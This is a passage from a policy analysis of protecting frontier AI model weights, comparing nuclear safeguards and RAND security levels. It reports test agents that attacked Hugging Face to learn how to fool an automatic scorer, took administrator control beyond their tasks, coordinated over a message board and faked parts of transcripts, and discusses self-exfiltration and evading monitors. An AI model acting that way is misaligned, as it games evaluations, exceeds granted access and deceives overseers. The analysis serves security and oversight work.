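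In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In November, Kovacs's *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) described another internal OpenAI model that tried to reach the internet when its approved connection failed. These cases make it hard to dismiss the July attack as a freak event at one company, though none of them was reported to involve weights.

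### Scores or escape

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cites observers who consider the July incident the first real case of AI escaping human control, but the evidence suggests that the agents were only trying to pass a test. METR found that agents with impossible exercises wanted a general way to fool the automatic scorer, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI says they were looking for the answers instead. The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board.

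The setting also mattered. When OpenAI later repeated the exercises with the instructions and software its customers' models get, the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in early experiments. The attack on Hugging Face also wound down as many of the agents' runs ended, which is not how one would expect an escape to finish.

This seems right about what the agents were doing, but it is only partly reassuring, because a network boundary protects weights equally well or badly whatever the motive for crossing it. The agents crossed several boundaries, obtained administrator control, found storage outside the company and coordinated over days. A model copying out its weights would need to do much the same. The agents showed no interest in the weights file, but a task could give them a reason to copy it. Anthropic considers it at least somewhat plausible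 that a model would start an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company to get around permissions or limits on use. The agents in July also knowingly broke rules, joining the attack even though, according to METR, they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

The agents also tried to hide some of what they did. METR found that agents had successfully faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, because they thought the scorer would read them. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings are hard to reconcile without knowing which records each examined. An investigator examining a suspected leak of weights would depend on those records.

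### Between the safety team and the security team

OpenAI concluded that agents' behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", as the weeks before the attack show. When responders traced the June alert to an authorised test, the activity no longer looked like an intrusion, and the test continued. In early July they responded to the takeover as security staff normally would, closing the hole, replacing the credentials and telling the software's maker. None of this changed the models, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some of them for probing their surroundings and that those models had done so more often as training went on.

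The people who might have seen the pattern did not have all the information. One team had noticed the messages between agents in May, but in July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Someone who knew only about the July break-in had good reason to think that a repair would end the problem. A safety researcher who also knew about the messages might have asked why the models kept attacking the same service.

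OpenAI has since added a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident plan. The procedure is to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may decide to halt the work. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Governments could recreate this gap on a larger scale. If one regulator received reports of accidents and another received reports of intrusions, a developer might report an event like the one in June to neither, since no outsider had broken in and nobody had been harmed yet. A reporting rule could avoid this by specifying the event to report, such as a model gaining access that its developer had not granted, and leaving its classification until later.

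### Whether to count the model as an insider

Thiergart's proposal to treat advanced models as insiders seems less speculative now than it did in 2025. The agents in July had legitimate access to OpenAI's systems and used it to get more, as a disloyal employee might. Such agents are harder to guard against than employees, because background checks and the fear of prison do not apply to them and hundreds can act together within hours.

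Existing security programmes may not cover threats from the models themselves. In April Anthropic said that it aimed to protect its weights against most non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders". It excluded sophisticated insiders, which it defined as those who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. It also said that Mythos Preview occasionally gets relatively sensitive internal access. Anyone who adopts a similar standard has to specify which kind of insider a model is, because that determines whether the standard covers it. By the end of August Anthropic was naming "our own models hacking out of Anthropic systems" as a risk alongside weight theft.

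Developers have a counter-argument, which is that they would catch a model in time. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably give itself away by trying more than once. Suppose that the model has n good opportunities and tries each one independently with the same probability. Then, whatever that probability is:

chance of exactly one attempt ≤ (1 − 1/n)^(n − 1)

The chance that the model tries exactly once is at most 44% with three opportunities, and this limit falls towards 37% as the number grows. The model is therefore more likely than not to either never try or try at least twice, and a second attempt gives the monitors another chance to catch it. This argument works for gradual harms such as sabotaged research. It is much weaker for weight theft, because a single success can be permanent, and Anthropic accepts that monitoring after the fact is unsuitable for actions nobody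 can undo. The assumption that attempts are independent also looks doubtful now that agents have shared discoveries with one another.

In its August risk report, Anthropic again argued that it would catch and contain a self-exfiltration attempt. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was unconvinced, noting that Anthropic had missed its models' break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure led it to look. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the recent hacking incidents.

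One argument against building policy on self-exfiltration is that nobody has reported a model doing it outside a test. The high rates come from experiments that gave the model a motive or an order. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents than about models acting on their own. As Air and colleagues note, Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the abilities that trigger its stronger protections, and OpenAI no longer treats it as a reason to delay a release. In April Anthropic argued that the benefit of catching Mythos Preview in an escape attempt might outweigh the damage if the attempt succeeded, because the model could do little once it escaped. That judgement applied to one model and will need revising as models improve. Still, rules written around an imagined escape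 could take money and attention that defences against thieves need now.

Much of this objection concerns measures whose only purpose is to contain a model. It is a weak argument against extending to models the controls that a developer already needs for human insiders. A rule can define "insider" to include AI agents with access to internal systems, so that limits on access and outgoing data also apply to them. It can also require developers to report any attempt by a model to access weights without permission. The more expensive measures could wait for such a report, but they should not wait for a successful escape, because by then the weights would already be outside the developer's systems.

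## Testing the comparison with nuclear material

Owners of nuclear material worry about theft and accidents, while other countries worry that an owner may secretly turn civil material into weapons. Governments have separate rules for each of these problems, with different inspectors and legal duties. Someone who proposes to treat model weights "like nuclear material" could mean any of these sets of rules, and some transfer to AI much better than others.

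### Counting plutonium

A state can lawfully own plutonium or enriched uranium for power stations and research, but it could use the same material to make bombs. Nuclear safeguards check that it hasn't. Most countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons have a *comprehensive safeguards agreement*, which covers all the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. The IAEA looks for diversion of the material a state has declared, for secret production at declared plants, and for anything the state never declared. It accepts that it can't give absolute assurance, and aims to make early detection likely enough to deter a government from trying.

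Much of the work resembles auditing a warehouse. The operator keeps records, inspectors make their own measurements, and the two should agree:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200, ships 150 and ends the year with 548. Two kilograms are unaccounted for. Some of that may be stuck in pipes and filters, and some may be measurement error, so inspectors have to judge whether these causes could explain the whole gap. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements.

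To plan inspections, the IAEA has to decide how large a loss matters and how quickly it must notice one. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The *conversion time* is how long the state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon if everything else were ready.

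| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | as for the metal | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one in fuel that has been in a reactor | as for the metal | 1–3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

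Inspectors need to look more often when the conversion time is shorter. *Detection time* is the IAEA's term for the time it has to notice a step towards a weapon.

These thresholds partly reflect the cost of inspections. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that a significant quantity is more than the minimum needed to make a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its member states would have to pay for the extra inspections.

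A state that wants to cheat can remove a significant quantity at once (*abrupt diversion*) or take small amounts until they add up to one (*protracted diversion*). It can falsify records, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection. It can also run a whole programme without declaring it. After inspectors discovered undeclared nuclear work in some countries, the IAEA spent much of the 1990s moving from checking declared plants towards assessing each state as a whole.

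The International Nuclear Safety Group, which advises the IAEA, noted in a 2010 report that seals and cameras may help to detect a theft of nuclear material but do not necessarily prevent one.

### Guarding plutonium

Responsibility for a country's physical protection regime "rests entirely with that State", according to the treaty text in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005). The IAEA writes guidance and sends peer-review missions to states that ask for them, but the treaty gives it no right to inspect guards and fences.

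States were slow to accept even this much. The original Convention, adopted in 1979, required them to protect civil material only during international transport. The amendment was meant to fill the gaps, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 110-24*. It extended protection to facilities and to material in use, storage and domestic transport, though military material is still excluded. States adopted the amendment in July 2005, but it did not enter into force for Canada, for example, until May 2016, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2016).

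Under the amended Convention, a state must protect material against theft and sabotage, be ready to find and recover anything stolen, and limit the harm from any release of radiation. It must also apply 12 principles as far as is reasonable and practicable. Under these principles, it should assign this work to an authority independent of whoever promotes nuclear energy, and make the licence holder primarily responsible for protection on site. It should base its requirements on a current assessment of the threat, match them to the consequences of a loss, and make an intruder defeat several layers of protection.

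More detailed advice is in an IAEA document called INFCIRC/225. Lackner (2025), in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, traces it to recommendations from 1972, which the agency expanded and published under that number in 1975 and has since revised five times. The current version is the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), and a sixth revision was in preparation by 2024. INFCIRC/225 is not binding by itself, but suppliers can make following it a condition of sale. DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, explains that some bilateral agreements make it binding for the material supplied under them. An American export rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires protection in the receiving country to be at least comparable to INFCIRC/225.

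The protection rules sort material into categories with their own thresholds. Category I, which requires the strictest protection, starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, if the material has not been in a reactor. These thresholds are a quarter and a fifth of the IAEA's significant quantities, so 3 kilograms of plutonium requires the strictest protection even though it is less than half the significant quantity used for inspections. Rules for model weights might also need separate thresholds for guarding a model and inspecting its owner.

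Guards and barriers work together in a particular way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from an association of AI developers, describes the sequence as detection, delay and response. A fence or a vault will not hold a determined intruder forever, but it only has to hold long enough:

delay after detection > time the responders need

This condition applies almost unchanged to weights. OpenAI's shutdown in July 2026 began too late to meet it for a two-terabyte file on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Limiting outbound traffic to a tenth of that speed would have extended the transfer to about 44 hours, which is ample time to respond if someone is monitoring it.

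### What changes when the material is a file

The warehouse audit fails for model weights because copying leaves the original in place. Suppose a developer begins the month with six authorised copies, makes three more, deletes two and finds seven at the end. The count would balance even if a thief had an eighth. The developer therefore has to track what people and programs read and what leaves the network, instead of what remains in storage. Much as in protracted diversion, a thief could send out a small slice of the file each day, staying below the daily alarm threshold, and assemble the slices elsewhere. To catch this, the developer has to add up outgoing data over weeks.

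Recovery is also much less useful for stolen weights than for stolen nuclear material, so preventing the theft matters more. The Convention obliges states to help one another recover and return stolen nuclear material. Once plutonium is recovered, the thief no longer has it, but police who seize a hard drive of stolen weights can't know whether it was the only copy. The duty to warn other countries is still useful, since cloud companies might refuse to run the stolen model if they could recognise it.

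On the other hand, model weights can be encrypted, unlike plutonium. A thief cannot use an encrypted copy without the key, and a developer can make every encrypted copy useless, including stolen ones, by destroying the only key. But the machines that run a model ordinarily decrypt its weights first, and an intruder with enough control of those machines can read the decrypted weights. Encryption also protects the weights only as well as the developer protects the key. The key may be just 32 bytes long, so no practical limit on outgoing data would stop an intruder from sending it out.

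Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while a leading model's advantage over free alternatives now lasts for months. Nuclear safeguards can end when material has been used up or diluted until it is unusable. Similarly, a regulator could relax its security requirements for a model once an open-weight model could do the same dangerous things. It should not relax them merely because the model is old, since an old model keeps its dangerous abilities.

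Finally, nuclear material cannot act on its own. A plant can vet its staff and lock up its material, but an AI agent can be both the insider and the asset being protected. This also weakens layered defence, which works best when an intruder has to overcome each layer separately. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared what they found, and one stolen administrator password may get an intruder through several layers at once.

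### Who takes the weights

How much these differences matter depends on who is responsible for the loss. When an outsider steals weights, or an employee steals them for someone else, physical protection is the right model. Most of the Convention's principles then apply with little change beyond terminology. The state would assess the threat, perhaps with intelligence that companies don't have, and an independent authority would set requirements in proportion to the harm a theft could do. The developer would be responsible for meeting them. Countries can also share a standard without an international inspectorate, as they did with INFCIRC/225, which spread through advice and conditions of sale. The US government could attach similar conditions to exports of advanced chips. But the nuclear arrangements took decades to develop, and AI developers now release new models every few months.

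If a developer has promised never to use its most capable model for offensive hacking and its own government orders it to do so, complying would be diversion. Better security against theft would not prevent this. Nuclear safeguards are the closest precedent because they subject the lawful owner to inspection.

However, the nuclear precedent depends on a promise to verify and a clear line that an inspector can see the owner cross. Nuclear inspectors look for material leaving peaceful activities. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that AI has no equivalent of the sharp distinction between civil and military nuclear programmes. The same weights can be used to draft a contract and then, on the same chips and within the same hour, to search for vulnerabilities in another country's power grid. An inspector who counted copies of the weights would see no change. To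 detect one, the inspector would have to see what the model was doing, which would expose every customer's business.

Even nuclear safeguards have exceptions. With an IAEA arrangement, a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement may take material out of inspection for a military use that it has not promised to avoid, such as a submarine's reactor. Armed forces already have many uses for AI, so the exceptions to an AI agreement might cover more activity than its restrictions.

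A closer parallel is the misuse of a declared reactor. In the IAEA's example, a state puts undeclared uranium in the reactor, leaves it there until some has turned into plutonium, and takes it out. The reactor never moves, and all its declared fuel is still present. A developer could similarly use a declared model to train an undeclared one by distillation. An inspector would need to monitor the computing, because an accurate list of declared models would not reveal the distillation.

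The nuclear precedent is weakest in the countries where AI verification would matter most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states, and they have *voluntary offer agreements* instead of comprehensive ones. Each state gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, from which the agency selects some to inspect, and each can withdraw material on agreed terms. For 2024, the IAEA could conclude only that material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn as the agreements allowed, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The United States and China account for more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing supply, according to the Bulletin's article. An "IAEA for AI" that checked those two countries would therefore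 require them to accept much more than the IAEA has ever obtained from them.

None of the nuclear regimes fits a case where the model itself copies out its weights. Nuclear safeguards are designed to detect a state that has broken a commitment, and here there may be no such state. Nuclear security is designed to stop malicious people. The International Nuclear Safety Group says that safety specialists study natural events, equipment failures and human mistakes, which it contrasts with deliberate acts intended to get around protective measures. A model that copies out its weights to finish a task could fall into both categories. The cause would be a fault in its training or instructions, which is a safety problem, but once it started, the model could look for a way past each barrier, as an intruder would.

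Safety engineers at nuclear plants often calculate the probability of an accident from the failure rates of separate parts. Security specialists usually avoid such calculations because an intelligent attacker's actions are not random. They ask whether the defences would hold against a specified attacker, which regulators call the *design basis threat*. The security approach seems safer for self-exfiltration, but a developer should still investigate the training that produced the behaviour, as a safety engineer would.

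### The "fissile core" of AI

Arguello's summary in *The Blind Spot in AI Governance* makes the nuclear comparison most literally, calling model weights the "fissile core" of AI. Arguello mainly criticizes publishing weights, which gives anyone a working system that nobody can switch off. Arguello reasons that if weights are the source of danger, developers should protect them instead of giving them away to potentially harmful people.

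Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, explain that a group without state backing might be able to build a crude nuclear device from public information but lacks the material, so governments concentrate on guarding the material. Frontier AI is in a similar position. The general methods are widely known, and anyone with money can rent enough chips to run a few copies of a model. But few organisations can pay to train a leading model, and the weights that result are kept in relatively few places. A government that wants to keep a dangerous ability away from criminals would get more for its money by guarding those places than by trying to suppress knowledge that has already spread. Preventing the first theft is especially important because stolen copies can't be recovered.

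AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues against the comparison. It says that nuclear controls work because a few countries can withhold an ingredient that every bomb needs, and that AI has no such ingredient. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them to China in large numbers, and developers need fewer of them as methods improve. Trained models are software, which people can copy indefinitely, and companies want many customers to use them. AI also becomes more valuable gradually, whereas even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. And if open models a few months behind the leading ones are good enough for most purposes, controlling the leading ones achieves little.

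Part of this does not apply to weight security. A company can sell a model's answers to many customers without giving any of them the weights. The owner of unpublished weights can withhold them as long as nobody steals them. The point about chips concerns whether rivals can train their own models, which is separate from whether they can take someone else's.

The argument about substitutes is much harder to answer, because plutonium has no downloadable substitute, while a guarded model may have one that is six months behind it. If guarding the weights only delays the spread of an ability until the next good open-weight release, the term "fissile core" overstates what guarding them achieves. AI Frontiers itself acknowledges that export controls can gain time and asks how a government will use it, a question that also applies to protecting weights. Six months could be enough to fix the software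 flaws that a new model can find, or to tighten checks on companies that make DNA to order. If nobody uses the time, protecting the weights will do little more than delay the harm.

The phrase also wrongly implies that weights are the countable part of AI. Chips are better suited to IAEA-style accounting because weights cannot run without them, and they are physical objects with serial numbers that a thief cannot duplicate. Even so, running a single copy of a stolen model takes far too few chips for the buyer to stand out among legitimate ones. Chip accounting could therefore reveal someone running the model at scale but would probably miss a small group.

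Model weights may be more like nuclear secrets than nuclear material. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, a doctrine known as "born secret". Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* considers how the doctrine might apply to what AI models can reveal. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The government had no way to take back what people had read, as it could have recovered stolen uranium.

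### The locked door

Nuclear engineers have long known that protection against thieves can interfere with protection against accidents. In early 1983 a committee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American nuclear regulator, finished a study of how security rules affected safe operation. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 83-36* (1983) reported that the committee had visited five sites and found no significant harm to safety so far. But the committee did find a risk that, in an emergency, operators might need to reach equipment behind a locked door when the computer controlling the lock had failed or someone had made a mistake with the entry code.

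The remedies were mostly modest. Plants could keep backup keys, and could let interior doors unlock when the power failed if they then posted guards there. The NRC also advised against two features that some plants had installed with its encouragement, individual entry codes and a system that blocked entry for anyone whose last exit had not been recorded. Backups can also fail, and in a separate analysis of locked doors the NRC assumed a 1% chance that an operator would have no working override, for instance because someone had lost the key.

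The International Nuclear Safety Group describes the same conflict more generally. A barrier that delays attackers can also delay firefighters or block an escape route. Other measures improve both safety and security. The thick containment building around a reactor keeps radiation in after an accident and makes an assault harder. Limits on who may enter a vital area reduce both mistakes and theft.

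Limits on outgoing data and on access to the weights serve both purposes, since they restrict a thief and a misbehaving model alike. Spare equipment makes a reactor safer and also harder to sabotage, because an attacker has to disable more than one system. A spare copy of the weights likewise protects a developer against damage and tampering, but it gives a thief another place to steal them from. Using an AI system to guard the network could be worse. It may catch intruders faster than people can, but it needs wide access to do so, and that access would help a model that was trying to escape.

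Developers also have to decide what should happen when a control breaks. A door in a nuclear facility may need to open because people could die behind it. If the monitoring of a weights store fails, locking the store is usually better, because the staff are in no danger and most customers can wait. But a hospital might depend on the model, or the safety team might need the weights to find out why it had misbehaved. An emergency override would handle these cases, but only if a model using stolen staff credentials could not operate it. Requiring a physical key is one way to ensure this.

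The two professions also disagree about secrecy. Safety staff at nuclear plants share accounts of failures widely so that other plants can avoid the same failures, while security staff tell as few people as possible. The July attack shows why an AI developer needs both approaches. A detailed account of how agents escaped from a test environment could help an intruder repeat the escape, but OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to discover its own incidents. A developer could give other laboratories the technical details in confidence and publish them once they have all fixed the vulnerability.

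## Setting the level of protection

RAND's five security levels work much like the design basis threat in nuclear security, because each is defined by the attacker that the defences should stop. The levels rest on expert judgement, although companies and newspapers now quote them as if they were measurements. Anyone who wants to write "SL4" into a rule should know how RAND arrived at it.

### From attacks to levels

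RAND interviewed 32 people, including national security officials, senior security staff at frontier AI companies and two insider-threat specialists. It then built the levels in four steps.

The grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, combine an attacker's money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access into a single scale. An attacker at each grade can do everything that those at lower grades can. The grades apply to operations, so one intelligence service could run many routine operations at OC4 and an occasional top-priority one at OC5.

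RAND then listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights. They fall into nine categories and include running unauthorised code, bribing staff, tampering with a supplier's equipment and seizing a site by military force. RAND included an attack if it found evidence that someone had carried it out, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. For newer attacks, including several aimed specifically at AI systems, RAND required only that most of the experts who commented thought them likely. The list includes distillation, so it covers more than theft of the file.

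In the third step, experts scored, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each attack was for each grade of attacker against an average technology company with only basic defences. They judged eight of the 38 attacks likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that worries only about criminals may never have considered those eight.

Finally, RAND assigned each defensive measure to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for the attack that the measure counters. In an invented example, experts score the theft of data through a computer's radio emissions at 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so shielding against it first appears in SL4. RAND adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, partly to add independent layers of defence in case one fails.

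| Level | Operations it should stop | Typical demands, on top of the level below |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks (OC1) | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, logs of every sensitive interaction, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and insiders (OC3) | Access to weights only through restricted software, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
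| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups (OC4) | Isolated storage, output limits enforced in hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

None of these levels is a guarantee. According to RAND, an SL4 system can "likely thwart" most of the operations it is meant for, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The number of attempts matters too. If each of n independent operations has the same chance p of success, then:

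chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each operation has a 5% chance of success, attackers who run ten operations have a 40% chance of getting the weights at least once. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though they have many other targets.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Most specialists therefore agree on roughly what an SL2 rating means, but not on what an SL5 rating means.

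### The attacker or the checklist

Each level is defined by the attacker it should stop and has a benchmark, which is RAND's list of measures for stopping that attacker. RAND offered the lists as a starting point, not as a complete standard or compliance regime, and expected them to need correction over time.

Because AI has improved at hacking, a developer that has installed every SL3 measure from 2024 may no longer be able to stop the criminals that SL3 is supposed to stop. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic concluded in its September 2026 threat report that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. In tests also covered by CyberScoop, the UK AI Security Institute found that a preview of Claude Mythos raised what non-experts and apprentice-level hackers could achieve and narrowed the gap between them. Skill is only one part of an attacker's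 grade, however, and a criminal with a good model still lacks embassies, cable-tapping ships and spies in a supplier's factory.

The more workable arrangement is for the law to specify the attacker that developers must defend against and for a technical body to revise the list of security measures. The design basis threat and INFCIRC/225 have a similar relationship in nuclear security. If the law copied RAND's lists instead, it would go out of date without anyone noticing, because every developer could still comply. Naming only the attacker would keep the law current but give developers little idea of what to build.

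### A draft standard for SL5

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart co-leads, is trying to make SL5 possible. Its participants include AI company decision-makers, data centre operators, chip providers and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group published a preliminary draft in March 2026, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes as version 0.1.

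The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an *overlay* on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency that high-security organisations commonly use. An overlay lists only what is new or different for a particular purpose. As updated in June, the draft has 43 controls in 10 families: access control, configuration management, identification and authentication, physical protection, programme management, personnel, acquisition, supply chains, communications, and the integrity of systems and information. An organisation that met all 43 would still fall short of SL5, because it would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. Thiergart and colleagues plan to map those in later versions.

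The draft is meant to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, years to work, and up to $1 billion. It covers the integrity and availability of a developer's critical assets as well as their confidentiality, whereas RAND considered only theft. It also protects research and software that could help a rival build a comparable model.

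The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The first draft concentrates on whatever takes longest to prepare:

- **Buildings.** The draft starts from the US government's construction rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence, with shielding against leaked radio signals and controlled entrances. A developer would have trouble adding these to a finished data centre full of working machines.
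- **Hardware.** AI chips would have to protect the weights even if an intruder controlled the computer around them. Chip makers need years to develop such features, and a customer has no influence over a design that is already finished. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs generally leave physical attacks out of account.
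- **Staff.** The draft has five tiers of vetting and monitoring, and the top tiers require interviews with both the candidate and their references. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

The design could also change how developers train models. Machines that read the most sensitive weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, with a physical cap on outgoing data. Any data over the cap would have to leave on encrypted drives. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, or might require someone to carry drives between buildings each day.

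The main intended user is a company close to fully automating AI research, and according to the draft, OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. So even if the task force meets its target, the protection may not be ready before the systems that need it. Switching on the protection also takes six months. A developer that waited for a finished model to fail a capability test would have to leave the model under weaker protection for that time or stop work on it. Developers therefore have to base the decision to move to SL5 on a forecast.

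### Which models need which level

RAND's levels do not determine how much protection a given model needs, and the SL5 draft lets each organisation designate its own "covered models". Developers have tried to provide a rule for choosing the level of protection in their safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as models become more dangerous.

Before version 3.0, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the protections each one required, and the company committed to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that version 3.0 separated what Anthropic will do alone from measures that it thinks make sense only if competitors match them. The company argued that it might fall behind if it took those measures alone, which it considers bad for safety.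 According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of the change, the company also cited RAND's judgement that robust protection against states was not yet possible.

The blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy's recommendations for the industry include SL4 and protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections for its own models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has a separate appendix for commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic therefore endorses SL4 as a goal for the whole industry but has not promised to reach it alone.

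Google DeepMind linked capabilities to RAND's security levels more directly. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required a "High" standard of security once a model reached High capability in biology, hacking or AI self-improvement. OpenAI described that standard with a list of security practices and did not tie it to a RAND level.

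Google DeepMind's approach is more informative to outsiders because a RAND security level indicates which attackers the company expects to stop, whereas a "High" standard could mean protection against criminals at one company and against spies at another. But a level in a framework is still only a recommendation or a company's own promise, and Anthropic's revision shows that a company can change a promise that it finds too burdensome to keep alone.

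### Misuse and misalignment as triggers

Google DeepMind set a low level of protection for models that could help with weapons or hacking, reasoning that the people they would help most have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal them. This overlooks capable thieves who might publish the weights, which would give those people access too. To guard against misuse, developers should base the level on the strongest attacker who might use the model harmfully or release it.

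A misalignment trigger depends instead on how well the model itself could get past the developer's controls. The two triggers can imply very different levels of protection for the same model. A state or a terrorist group might badly want a model that is superb at designing proteins but cannot operate a computer, yet that model has no means of copying itself anywhere. A general-purpose hacking agent with mediocre scientific knowledge might offer a well-resourced state little that it lacks, but still be able to break out of a weakly protected network.

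The triggers are most likely to coincide for automated AI research. A state would gain a great deal from stealing a model that can improve other models, and such a model would also need wide access to its developer's code and computers. For other abilities, a developer should estimate the level of protection each threat requires and use the higher one for measures that work against both thieves and models. It can then add the remaining measures for whichever threat requires them.

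Hacking ability deserves its own trigger because it would make a model more valuable to a thief and the model would need it to escape. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog analysis of the company's report, notes that offensive hacking is not one of the four threat models in Anthropic's policy and has no threshold there. The analysis also found that hacking drove more changes in the August report than anything else, including in its appendix on weight security. Anthropic was evidently responding to the risk, but its own rules did not require a particular level of protection because of it.

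### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently verify the report.

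Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterised the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to a precise rating. An outside reviewer can't see who holds the encryption keys or test whether an alarm works, and could miss a good defence as easily as a weakness.

The objection is weaker against the overall finding, because Anthropic had already conceded much of it. In its August risk report, as Faisal describes it, the company acknowledged that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It put sophisticated insiders "out of scope", along with state attackers who use novel chains of *zero-days* (software flaws still unknown to the software's maker). Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the necessary standard and that it was investing heavily to meet it.

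Anthropic could exclude state attackers and still meet SL3, because SL4 and SL5 are the levels meant to stop them. Excluding sophisticated insiders is harder to reconcile with SL3. RAND includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, and reducing the danger from employees is one of that level's main goals. Anthropic's own description of its defences therefore suggests that it has not fully reached SL3, regardless of what RAND could see. The size of the gap depends on who counts as a sophisticated insider. Anthropic's definition is based on access to systems that process weights, so it could include some staff at the cloud companies whose machines run its models.

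The rating for OpenAI is based on the newspaper's sources and Rosen's assessment. The July incident is some independent evidence for it, because agents took administrator control inside the company's systems and OpenAI took weeks to recognise what was happening. An SL3 system is supposed to detect unusual activity and have a second layer of defence if the first fails.

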